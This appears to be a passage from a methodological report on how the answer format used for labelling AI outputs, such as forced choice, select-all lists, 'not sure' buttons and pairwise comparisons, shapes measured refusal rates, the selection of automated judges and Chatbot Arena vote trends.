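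Those two figures are similar, but the first includes lucky guesses. After the usual correction for guessing, listeners heard the difference in about 55% of trials, so some of them may have stated preferences between clips they couldn't tell apart. But finding the odd clip among three is harder than comparing two, which could explain part of the gap.

A "no preference" option also distinguishes indifference from disagreement. For some pairs of systems, most listeners had a preference but disagreed about which system was better. Under forced choice, an even split could mean either that listeners disagreed or that they had no preference.

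### When there is no hidden answer

"Not sure" suits the dot experiment because one pattern has more dots and the judge is uncertain which. In the half-refusal, no fact is hidden from the labeller, so hesitating between "complied" and "refused" because both fit reflects indeterminacy rather than uncertainty.

None of these experiments can show which format gives the most accurate label for a blend, because researchers calculated error rates from an answer key and a blend may not have a single correct answer. The theories also assume that evidence favours one answer or the other and that doubt means the evidence is weak, but in the half-refusal the evidence for both labels is strong.

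Splitting "not sure" answers in half can be especially misleading for blends. If labellers mark 100 half-refusals as "not sure", the split gives 50 "complied" and 50 "refused". A model that fully answered half the requests and flatly refused the rest would get the same result, although its users would have a very different experience.

Asking about certainty doesn't solve this either. A labeller may be certain that the reply is half a refusal, but if she has to choose "refused" and then "certain", her answers will match those for a flat refusal.

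Evaluators can partly separate the two kinds of doubt by giving a random half of the labellers more help, such as extra time or a worked solution. If that half answers "not sure" less often than the other half, at least some of the doubt was uncertainty. A new guideline, such as "count any refusal as refused", could also remove doubt about the half-refusal, but it would do so by changing the question rather than by helping labellers find the answer.

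## Mathematical models of what a forced answer loses

A labeller who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable for a partial refusal still has to choose one, and the evaluator sees only that choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model this step mathematically in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* in an earlier draft). The researchers wanted to choose better among language models that grade other models' outputs, but their equation also applies to human labelling.

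### From reasonable labels to one button

The model starts with the judge's response set, which contains every label the judge finds reasonable. For the question "Is this a refusal?", the set can be {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}. The response-set distribution, θ, gives the share of judges who have each set when they work carefully.

Two tables of probabilities, or matrices, link θ to the recorded answers. The error matrix, E, gives the chance that a judge who holds one set reports another by mistake, for example because she missed a sentence. The forced-choice matrix, F, gives the chance that a judge with a particular set presses each button. If O stands for the share of presses each button gets, then

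O = F(Eθ)

Eθ is the mix of response sets after mistakes, and F turns that mix into button presses.

Suppose that 20% of judges hold {yes} for the half-refusal, 40% hold {no} and 40% hold {yes, no}. Nobody makes mistakes, and judges who hold both labels press "yes" a quarter of the time. The forced-choice matrix is then:

| Button | Judge holds {yes} | Judge holds {no} | Judge holds {yes, no} |
|---|---|---|---|
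| "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "No" | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The share of "yes" presses is

1 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.30

When judges must choose one answer, 30% of presses are "yes" and 70% are "no". But 60% of the judges find "yes" reasonable and 80% find "no" reasonable. These figures add up to more than 100% because 40% of judges find both answers reasonable. Forced choice therefore halves the apparent support for "yes" but lowers it for "no" by only 10 points.

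Mistakes also change the result. If one in ten of the judges who accept both labels overlooks the copying instructions, 4% of all judges move from {yes, no} to {yes}, and the share of "yes" presses rises to 33%. A select-all list removes the effect of F but not of E, so this mistake would remain and the list would show 76% of judges accepting "no" instead of 80%.

### Different opinions behind the same 30%

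Now suppose that 30% of judges hold {yes}, 70% hold {no} and nobody holds both. Forced choice again gives 30% "yes" and 70% "no". These judges disagree about a reply that each finds clear, whereas many judges in the original group think the reply is a mixture.

The difference matters if an evaluator counts a reply as a refusal when at least half of the judges find that label reasonable. The half-refusal meets this cut-off in the original group, where 60% of judges find the label reasonable, but not in the other group, where 30% do. An evaluator who applies the cut-off to button presses will decide that the reply is not a refusal in either group, because only 30% of the presses are for "refusal" in both. Hiring more judges won't help, because that share would stay the same.

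Even knowing F exactly does not determine how many judges find "yes" reasonable. If 30% of judges answer "yes", and a share c find both labels reasonable and answer "yes" a quarter of the time, then 0.30 − 0.25c find only "yes" reasonable and 0.70 − 0.75c find only "no" reasonable. Neither share can be negative, so c can be anywhere from 0 to 93%. The total share who find "yes" reasonable is 0.30 + 0.75c, which can be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

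Guerdan and colleagues prove that when judges make no mistakes, the button presses determine θ if and only if the task is "fully specified", meaning it has as many answer options as possible response sets. A yes/no question has two answer options but three possible response sets. In the matrix above, the column for {yes, no} is a weighted average of the other two, so 100 judges who hold both labels produce the same expected record as 25 who hold only {yes} and 75 who hold only {no}.

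With a "maybe" button that means only "both are reasonable", each response set has its own button. The record for the half-refusal becomes 20% "yes", 40% "no" and 40% "maybe", and the evaluator can apply any cut-off to it. But if judges make mistakes, even this record gives Eθ instead of θ.

A tie-break rule can be enough if the evaluator needs only one figure. With the instruction "if both seem reasonable, press yes", 60% of judges would press "yes", which is exactly the share needed for the cut-off. But the evaluator would not know how many of those judges also accepted "no".

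Adding a button for every combination of labels soon becomes impractical. Three labels can form seven non-empty sets, and a five-point scale can form 31. Guerdan and colleagues had only eight ratings for each summary, scored from 1 to 5. They could not estimate the shares of 31 sets from so few ratings, so they reduced the scale to two categories. A select-all list avoids this growth in buttons because it needs only one box per label.

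### Whether response sets are the right target

Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the labels should decide what to do with mixed cases. One website may want to hide every comment that someone could reasonably call toxic, while another may want to hide only the clear cases. Under forced choice, the labellers make that decision, each in their own way, and the website cannot undo it later.

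One objection is that a forced answer may contain information that a response set lacks. Judges who think both labels fit the half-refusal might choose "no" three times out of four because they think it fits better. A select-all list would not record that preference, and the students who could tick several emotions did tick faint ones.

Another concern is that judges will tick every label. On the page for their code, Guerdan and colleagues answer that forcing a single choice only hides the uncertainty. That is true, but the evaluator can't tell replies apart if they all get both ticks. Asking judges to tick all the reasonable labels and then mark the best one would record both their uncertainty and their preference, but it would require a second question.

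It is unclear how much extra work response sets require. Guerdan and colleagues did not measure this, but they suggest that response sets could make a task with many labels harder and a yes/no task easier, because judges would not have to choose between two reasonable labels.

### Choosing an automated judge

An automated judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs in place of people. Before using one, evaluators usually compare several candidates' labels with human labels on a sample of outputs. A common measure is the hit rate, the share of outputs for which the candidate's most frequent label matches the most frequent human label.

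Choosing between models by their agreement with people's forced choices can favour the wrong one. Suppose two models label the half-refusal many times. Model A answers "yes" 30% of the time, and its response set never includes both labels. Model B has the same mix of response sets as the people in the original group, but when the set includes both labels, it answers "yes" three-quarters of the time.

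| Who labels | Answers "yes" when forced | Finds "yes" reasonable | Decision at the 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 60% | Refusal |
| Model A | 30% | 30% | Not a refusal |
| Model B | 50% | 60% | Refusal |

Model A matches the human raters' forced choices perfectly but makes the wrong decision, while Model B matches them less closely and makes the right one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that for any two measures of agreement, one can always construct a pair of candidate models that the measures rank differently, unless a rise in one measure guarantees a rise in the other. Measures based on forced choices and those based on response sets generally don't meet that condition.

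Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual accuracy and summary quality. Each model rated each item ten times when told to choose one label and ten times when told to choose every label that could reasonably apply. The researchers then measured how well each model could decide which outputs to filter out and estimate how common a property was. Models selected for their agreement with forced choices did up to 31% worse than models selected using response sets.

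That figure is the largest loss, not a typical one. In a task about whether a statement follows from a text, both approaches could lead to the same model. For the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and using GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. This happened even when the researchers assumed that people never accepted both labels, because the models sometimes did.

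In the draft's results for toxic online comments, which covered eight models, Mistral Small's filtering decisions best matched people's, but forced choice ranked it seventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the updated example on the code page, the best model is o3-mini, which was not in the draft, and forced choice ranks it fourth. These models are now old, so the rankings themselves have little practical use.

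### Assumptions in the toxicity results

The human side of these comparisons contains an assumption, because the datasets held only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to reconstruct people's response sets using a number called β. This is the chance that someone who pressed the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have found the positive label, "toxic", reasonable. The estimated share of people who accept the positive label is then

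share who press it + β × share who press the negative label

In the half-refusal example, "yes" is the positive label. Of the 70% who press "no", 30 points come from people who also accept "yes", so β is 30/70, or about 43%. The formula gives 0.30 + 0.43 × 0.70 ≈ 0.60, which is the correct value. The reply passes the 50% cut-off whenever β is above about 29%.

The researchers did not know β for people, so they tried a range of values based on the models' answers. The "best" model in the toxicity example is therefore best only if people resolve mixed cases as the researchers assumed. The experiment shows that forced choice could pick a poor automated judge, but not how often this happened with the people who labelled the data.

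The problem probably looked larger than it would in ordinary use because the researchers selected comments that people tended to disagree about. The answer options also differed slightly between people and models. The models chose among "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", while the human data combined "no" and "unsure" in one category, so some people counted as answering "no" may have been unsure.

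Evaluators can estimate β by asking some people for both a forced choice and a response set. About 100 such pairs seem to be enough to reconstruct the response sets fairly well, according to the code page. Knowing β helps even though, as shown earlier, knowing F doesn't, because β works backwards from the forced choice to the response set and so already contains information about how common mixed opinions are.

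In the experiments, models chosen with a small paired sample did almost as well as models chosen with complete response sets. But the researchers used a single β for all items in a task when they reconstructed the human response sets, and the method also assumed a single β, so the experiments could not show what happens when β varies between items.

In practice, β probably varies. Suppose half of the "no" presses in a paired sample come from half-refusals, with a β of 43%, and half from full answers, with a β of zero. The average β is about 21%. Using that average for the half-refusal gives 0.30 + 0.21 × 0.70 ≈ 0.45, which is on the wrong side of the cut-off. Evaluators should estimate β separately for outputs that look mixed, even though this takes more paired labels.

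When evaluators have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the share of presses for each option instead of just the majority label. They favoured a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this in the draft, but favour the Jensen–Shannon divergence on the code page. Evaluators could not have rejected Model A in the table above with either formula, since its presses match people's exactly.

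### When forced choice does the most damage

Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew everyone's response sets. They created 100 items and 50 automated judges and varied how people and automated judges chose when several labels fitted. When both leaned the same way, for example towards "toxic", selecting judges by hit rate worked about as well as selecting them by the other measures. When they leaned in opposite directions, selecting by hit rate often produced poor choices. In one such simulation, four automated judges tied for the best agreement, so the evaluator could easily have picked one that was not the best at the actual job.

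All the measures worked well with a fully specified answer list. One rating per item on such a list led to choices as good as those from three ratings per item on an ordinary list. An evaluator with a fixed budget could therefore gain more from a clearer answer list than from extra labellers.

These gains depend on how common mixed opinions are. In the simulated population, every possible mix of response sets was equally likely, so for a yes/no question, an average of one person in three has both labels in their response set. The gains would be smaller if most outputs were clear.

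Response sets also need enough judges. In the half-refusal example, 60% of judges accept "yes", but if an evaluator asks only five of them, there is a 32% chance that fewer than three will tick "yes". The reply then falls below the 50% cut-off by chance, even though the format is right.

Raters' mistakes distorted the rankings less than forced choice did. Guerdan and colleagues conclude on their code page that even noisy response sets, collected quickly, are a reliable guide for choosing an automated judge. However, the simulated mistakes were unrelated to the differences between the automated judges. Under the researchers' proof, the ranking can reverse if raters' mistakes resemble one judge's answers. For example, if raters and one judge both overlook the copying instructions, that judge will look better than one that takes them into account.

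Mistakes matter more when evaluators use the human labels directly to estimate how common refusals are. In the simulations, mistakes that favoured one label clearly biased these estimates, while mistakes spread across the labels had little effect, even when frequent.

### How people and models settle the same doubt

Automated judges vary in their β, which is the clearest evidence that they settle mixed cases in different ways. For the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated values from 0.1 to 0.53. At 0.1, a model that answers "not fluent" would rarely accept "fluent" as well, while at 0.53 it would do so more than half the time. Models that differ this much cannot all resemble people, but without human response sets nobody can tell which comes closest.

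People and models may still find the same cases difficult. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which one moderators should deal with first. People tended to take longer on choices where the models reasoned more. This is useful for finding difficult items, but it does not mean that people and models make the same choice, since both could find the half-refusal difficult and still choose different answers.

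A model's uncertainty can also appear in the probabilities it assigns to different answers, but evaluators often keep only the most likely answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging over the whole distribution consistently worked better. If a model gives the half-refusal a 2 with 45% probability, a 3 with 40% and a 4 with 15%, the most likely score is 2, but the average is 2.7 because it also counts the probabilities of the higher scores.

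This recovers some of what a single answer loses, but not the response set. When a model is asked for one label, a 30% probability for "yes" could reflect a mixture of reasonable labels or uncertainty about which label is right. To distinguish the two, an evaluator also has to ask which labels are reasonable.

### Judges who choose differently

Guerdan and colleagues assume that all judges with the same response set for an output have the same chance of pressing each button. Real judges probably differ, since some may call any output that contains an apology a refusal and others may care mainly about whether the user got help.

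The equation still holds for one group of judges who differ in this way, because F can hold the group's averages. In the half-refusal example, the 25% could come from equal numbers of people who never press "yes" when both labels fit and people who press it half the time. But those averages may not fit another group. If the next team contains only people who press "yes" half the time when both labels fit, the share of "yes" presses becomes 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.40. The measured refusal rate for this reply rises by 10 points, although neither the model's behaviour nor the labellers' opinions have changed.

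The model also assumes that each judge's response set stays the same across formats. The experiments on borderline words give reason to doubt this, because an added answer may change how people read the others. For example, a "maybe" button could attract judges who would otherwise have found only "no" reasonable. The word "reasonable" is also open to interpretation, and lenient judges will tick more labels than strict ones.

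A split-ballot experiment could test this assumption. Half the labellers would answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the other half would tick every reasonable label. If the format leaves response sets unchanged, the share of "maybe" answers should equal the share of labellers who tick both "yes" and "no", apart from chance variation. For the half-refusal, both shares should be about 40%. A large gap would mean that at least one format had changed which labels people were willing to accept.

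### When no label is reasonable

In the published model, every judge finds at least one label reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues include a null answer, but only for when an automated judge returns an invalid character instead of a label. A degenerate output can leave a judge with no reasonable label (an empty response set), and their equation does not cover that case. The calculation below extends their equation and is not part of their work.

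Suppose labellers judge the looping packing list on a form that offers only "refused" and "complied", and none of them finds either label reasonable. In the original model, labellers choose only from their response sets, so these labellers would have nothing to choose. If the form requires an answer, they have to choose a label they reject, and F needs another column for the empty response set. Perhaps 30% choose "refused" because the hiker got no useful list, and 70% choose "complied" because the AI never declined.

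The record shows 30% "refused" and 70% "complied". The half-refusal would produce the same record if the labellers treated "refused" and "complied" as they treated "yes" and "no" in the earlier example. The evaluator could not tell whether most labellers accepted each label for a reply or nobody accepted either.

Empty response sets also change the direction of the possible error. When everyone accepts at least one label and makes no mistakes, forced choice can only understate how many people find a label reasonable, because everyone who presses it accepts it. Once some people accept no label, forced choice can overstate it too. For any label,

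share who accept it = share who press it + share who accept it but press another − share who press it without accepting it

For "refused", this gives 30 + 30 − 0 = 60% for the half-refusal and 30 + 0 − 30 = 0% for the loop.

Adding a "maybe" that means "both are reasonable" does not help with the loop. Some labellers would probably choose it because it seems less wrong than the other two, and the evaluator would then mistake a broken reply for a mixed one. To be fully specified, the list needs four answers: "refused", "complied", "both" and "neither". On a select-all form, a "none of these" box serves the same purpose as "neither".

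Loops can also distort which automated judge evaluators choose. In the example, the most common human label for a loop is "complied". A judge that labels every loop "complied" always matches that label, while one that labels every loop "refused" never does, although both are wrong. If loops make up 5% of the sample, the hit rates of two otherwise identical judges will differ by 5 percentage points. Evaluators can avoid this by excluding loops from the hit rate and testing separately whether each judge identifies them as broken.

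## Labelling experiments that change only the screen

Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how people would have answered on a different form. Other researchers have tested this directly, with split-ballot experiments that change only the labelling screen. In the most detailed of these, people labelled tweets rather than AI outputs, but they came from the kind of paid online workforce that also judges chatbots.

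### Five screens for the same tweets

For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues paid 917 people in the United States to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers took 3,000 tweets from an older collection and deliberately included many that earlier labellers had disagreed about. All the labellers read the same definitions and examples. Each then labelled up to 50 tweets on one of five screens, assigned at random. Three people labelled each tweet on each screen, which gave about 45,000 sets of labels.

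| Screen | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply or "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

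The select-all screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. A company that replaced it with the fourth design would record a quarter more hate speech in the same tweets.

Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after ticking one box, which is satisficing again, and perhaps favoured hate speech because it came first. But if they had, offensive language should have lost far more labels than hate speech. Compared with the average of the other four screens, offensive language labels fell by 11% and hate speech labels by 13%. The researchers also suggest that seeing the two labels together may have made people dwell on the difference between them. They could not separate these explanations, and regretted not testing a select-all screen with the labels in reverse order.

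In the last two designs, people saw all their tweets twice, and they applied each label less often when its question came in the second round. Tiredness is a likely reason, although the experiment did not test for it.

The researchers also took the most common answer for each tweet on each screen and measured agreement between screens with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For offensive language, answers from the select-all screen agreed less with those from the other four screens (0.63 to 0.66) than those four sets did with each other (0.70 to 0.74). For hate speech, all the figures were between 0.48 and 0.60. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even on the same screen, because three new people would not give exactly the same answers. The researchers could have measured how much by having a sixth group use one of the five screens.

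### Models trained on each set of labels

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, separately on the labels from each screen. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and averaged the results of ten training runs. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive labels and its accuracy on negative labels, so guessing would score 50%.

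When tested on the combined labels from all five screens, the model trained on select-all labels scored 77.2% for offensive language, while the other four scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, all five models scored between 68.1% and 70.4%, with the select-all model in the middle at 69.0%.

The select-all model was the worst at predicting offensive-language labels from its own screen, so its training labels were probably less consistent as well as fewer. Its low score on the combined test does not show this by itself, because four-fifths of the test labels came from other screens. That score could mean only that people using the select-all screen had a stricter standard.

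The screen used to collect the test labels also affected the models' scores. Models scored worse at detecting offensive language but better at detecting hate speech when the researchers tested them on select-all labels.

These are early results from a small model, and most of the differences are only two or three points. Modern models learn from far more labels, which would average out random mistakes but not a consistent shift caused by the screen, because that shift would affect every new label. Kern and colleagues found that no screen was clearly best and suggested using several.

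They also left open whether the format affects how language models label text. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that it does. Presenting items in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points, and a change that lowered the share for one model could raise it for another. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model to predict how people will react to a new screen.

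### The order of questions and tweets

A year before the five-screen experiment, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) tested simpler changes on the same kind of tweets. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, in which 1,007 people each labelled 20 tweets using one of three versions of the task. The table shows the results Kern and colleagues report, with the remainder calculated from them. The figures fit the design only if "offensive" means offensive but not hateful.

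| Version | Hateful | Offensive | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, choose the best label | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| "Hate speech?" first, "Offensive?" only after a no | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| "Offensive?" first, "Hate speech?" only after a yes | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The order of the questions seems to have changed the hate speech rate by 7.3 points. But in both two-step versions, people may have favoured the answer to the first question that let them skip the second. That answer was "yes, hateful" in the second row and "no, not offensive" in the third, and each was more common than in the other versions. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes the same behaviour in surveys, where people learn to say no when a yes leads to more questions.

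In the later experiment, everyone had to answer both questions, and swapping the order of the questions for each tweet changed the hate speech rate by only 1.4 points. The two experiments used different tweets, but the comparison suggests that skipping mattered more than order. Showing annotators three more questions when they answer no to "Did the model refuse?" could inflate the refusal rate in the same way.

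The tweets that people had just read strongly affected their labels. People labelled 51% of a middle group of tweets as hate speech if they had first seen less hateful ones, and 33% if they had first seen more hateful ones. A half-refusal may similarly look helpful after a run of flat refusals. A later study, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), also found that judgments depended on item order. Showing items in random order stops one sequence from affecting every labeller, but each person's answers still depend on what they saw before.

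Half of the labellers in the 2022 experiment also had a "don't know" button. Fewer than 3% of answers used it, and the split between the other labels stayed the same. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) still describes the value of such a button as unclear. Tweets may be a poor test of it, because a labeller who has read a tweet rarely lacks the information needed to label it, while someone grading unfamiliar code often does.

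### Ratings and comparisons of the same items

A larger change to the screen is to replace ratings of single outputs with comparisons between two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for the same replies from Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated model. People rated each reply from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with "equal" as a third answer. The researchers checked whether the reply with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

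Ratings and comparisons gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs of replies. The reply with the higher rating lost the comparison in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. Ratings produced ties for 41% of pairs, partly because two replies of slightly different quality can both get a 6.

People also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring agreement between the two formats the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%, so changing the format may have altered the verdicts no more than changing the people did.

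The researchers also used AI-generated ratings or comparisons to train reward models, which then picked the best of 64 replies to each prompt. Human judges compared the picked replies with those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges made direct comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. Bansal and colleagues concluded that an evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same format. However, the two models differed by only 0.7 points when judges gave ratings, so nearly all the evidence comes from the direct comparisons.

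*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* makes a cleaner comparison because the same experts used both formats. Five experts judged 50 Chinese paintings, and two other groups of five did the same with 50 paintings of other types. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on composition, brush technique and three other qualities. They also compared pairs of paintings, and could press a button to call a tie.

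The comparisons preserved the order of the paintings better than the ratings did. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings from comparisons scored 0.80 and those from ratings scored 0.70. The experts had made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of each. Part of the advantage may come from the short rating scale, since many of the 50 paintings tie when there are only five possible scores.

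The ratings recorded the level of quality, which comparisons do not. The researchers treated paintings as fixed points if the experts largely agreed on their ratings, and used the comparisons to place the other paintings around them. With these fixed points, the scores from two methods of converting comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them.

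AI evaluators could use a few outputs in the same way. If every labeller rates a particular looping reply 1, another reply that does no better than it in comparisons is probably broken too, even if it has beaten other broken replies. The experiment could not test this because all the paintings were competent.

### Ties and corrections for AI outputs

*SAM Audio* (2025) tests part of the problem. It introduces a system that extracts a requested sound, such as a barking dog, from a recording. Raters heard two systems' results side by side and scored each from 1 to 5. If the scores were equal, they had to choose a winner, which improved agreement between raters. Hearing both results together made estimates of the difference up to 20% more precise than rating one at a time, although each item took longer than a simple comparison.

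Like the dual-response design for shoppers, this format also records whether the winner was any good.

Beck reports an experiment with a task closer to an open-ended question. People checked labels that the researchers presented as AI-generated, and they corrected fewer mistakes when they had to supply the right value as well as flag the error. A grader who must type $81.60 before rejecting the wrong price may likewise let it pass. An evaluator could avoid this by recording the verdict first and asking for the correction on the next screen.

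Instructions can lead people to almost never choose an answer option. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), people comparing human and AI tutors were told to answer "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first seven annotators in the published results chose it in 11 of 840 judgments. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, which had no such instruction, people answered "equal" for 31% of pairs. The two studies used different material, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

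Researchers also test the effect of ties by recoding existing votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tries dropping the ties, splitting them, and counting them all against one model. Recoding shows how much a result depends on the treatment of ties, but not which reply the voters would have chosen without a tie button. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores responses to the same 300 prompts in several formats, including accept or reject and scales of 5 and 100 points, but its judges are language models.

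### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how people label the same hybrid or broken AI outputs when given a closed list, an open question or a list with "none of these", though such an experiment would be simple to design.

Researchers would first need outputs whose contents they know. They could write requests with two parts, like the one about the locked phone, and prepare replies that carry out both parts, one part or neither. They would then add some loops and some replies that only echo the prompt. Labellers would judge these in random order, each using one of the following screens:

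- "complied" or "refused"
- "complied", "refused" or "none of these"
- a text box
- separate questions about whether the reply carries out any part of the request and whether it refuses any part, each with "yes", "no" and "not sure"

The last screen is adapted from *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), in which 480 people judged images by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 can get two yeses, and a meaningless scribble can get ten noes. The study did not compare this format with others.

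A fifth group should use the same screen as the first, to show how much two groups differ by chance. Two coders would sort the text answers without seeing the replies. The main result would be how often the answers recorded on each screen matched the known contents. The clear replies would show whether labellers also choose "none of these" when a listed answer fits.

The experiment would need a moderate number of people. Suppose the share of "refused" answers for half-refusals falls from 30% on the first screen to 20% on the second. With independent answers, about 290 per screen would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% level. But a labeller who calls one half-refusal a refusal will probably do the same with the next. If each person judges 20 half-refusals and such habits account for 30% of the variation, the number of answers needed is

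290 × (1 + 19 × 0.30) ≈ 1,940

or about 97 people per screen. Kern and colleagues had about 180.

At the end, every labeller could answer a factual question about a few replies they had already labelled, such as whether one explained how to copy the photos. If most people who had pressed "refused" knew that the reply explained this, the screen had kept them from recording what they saw. If they had missed the explanation, a new button would help little, and the evaluator would need more careful labellers.

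### Survey methods or better labellers

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that AI developers should treat labelling as a kind of survey. In both, a person has to understand a question, find the relevant information, form a judgment and fit it to one of the answers offered. Survey researchers have spent decades studying how each step goes wrong. Developers could adopt their methods, which include interviewing people about how they understand a draft question, running small trials, timing answers and publishing the exact wording.

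Much of this case rests on an analogy with surveys, which usually ask people about themselves, whereas labellers judge one similar item after another. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter present many of their points as hypotheses, and they knew of no research on whether simpler wording improves labels. They cite the tweet experiment as clear evidence that separate screens improve training data, but the original paper, which Eckman and Kreuter co-wrote, did not find any screen clearly superior. The model trained on labels from the second screen in the table did beat the select-all model on three of the four published measures.

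A sceptic could argue that better labellers or clearer instructions would do as much as a new screen. The choice of labeller certainly matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on the same pairs of AI outputs and finds large disagreement about individual pairs. Beck's own research found that people whose first language was not English marked fewer English tweets as hateful. He also cites evidence that written guidelines improve labels.

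But neither remedy is reliable. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes a study in which labellers read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and moved their opinions towards it, yet agreement remained very low, with an alpha of 0.29. The paper also cites a case in which two expert moderators agreed only moderately. In the five-screen experiment, everyone had the same instructions and screens were assigned at random, but the hate speech rate still varied by almost seven points. Better instructions might have narrowed that range. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the instructions and the screen in the same experiment.

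Hybrid outputs are a more basic problem for the sceptic, because even an expert with clear instructions cannot label a response a partial refusal if the only buttons are "complied" and "refused".

Cost also favours changing the screen first. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter consider training and feedback for labellers expensive and hard to scale, while a developer redesigns a form only once. The new form can still cost more to use, since the split designs in the tweet experiment needed up to 100 screens per person instead of 50. Developers can also combine better forms with better support for labellers. Eckman (2025) recommends recruiting diverse labellers, paying them adequately and simplifying both the instructions and the form.

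## Records of votes and repeated ratings

The randomised labelling experiments each involved at most about a thousand people. Arena's records cover hundreds of thousands of voters over more than a year, long enough to see whether people use the same buttons differently as models improve, but those voters were not randomly assigned an answer format.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues analysed the public log of Chatbot Arena votes from 1 May 2023, two days after the site added its "both are bad" button, to 14 August 2024. Of almost 1.8 million blind votes, they kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0314 or models whose weights anyone can download. If people judge the same two models more harshly in June than in January, changes to the models should not be the reason.

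Over the whole period, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, this share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The share of ties stayed flat, so the extra "both are bad" votes came from people who would earlier have picked a winner. Those who still picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend. Over 7.4 months, that rate changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction (95% interval), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

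The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of these votes fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when the site had few voters and only a small set of early models. Since 92% of the votes date from 2024, the finding that the ranking is stable applies mostly to that year.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold model. A voter perceives the quality of two answers, q_A and q_B, and has a standard, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when

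max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. If the answers are worth 6 and 4, a voter with a standard of 5 picks the first. A voter with a standard of 7 rejects both, although she ranks them in the same order.

In this model, people vote "both are bad" only when neither answer is acceptable. If a packing list that repeats itself in a loop appears next to a good one, the good one wins. The number of "both are bad" votes therefore understates how often outputs are broken, because it leaves out broken outputs paired with acceptable ones.

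### Whether the voters changed

"Both are bad" votes can become more common because voters raise their standards or look more closely and notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues call both of these becoming pickier. But the answers could also have got worse, for example because the prompts got harder or a company changed how it runs a model.

The researchers tested the other explanations they could measure for the rise in "both are bad" votes. The rise was 1.63 points a month after they adjusted for the prompt's language, its difficulty and whether it involved code or mathematics. It was 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question English prompts, and 1.16 for models whose answers stayed about the same length. Programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, but "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.03 points a month between changes.

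The log contains only labels for the prompts and answers, not their text, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed. To explain the whole trend, the bias from these unrecorded differences would have to be 36 times as strong as the bias from the recorded ones under the researchers' main assumption. It would have to be only 2.7 times as strong if prompts can account for more of the variation in votes than that assumption allows.

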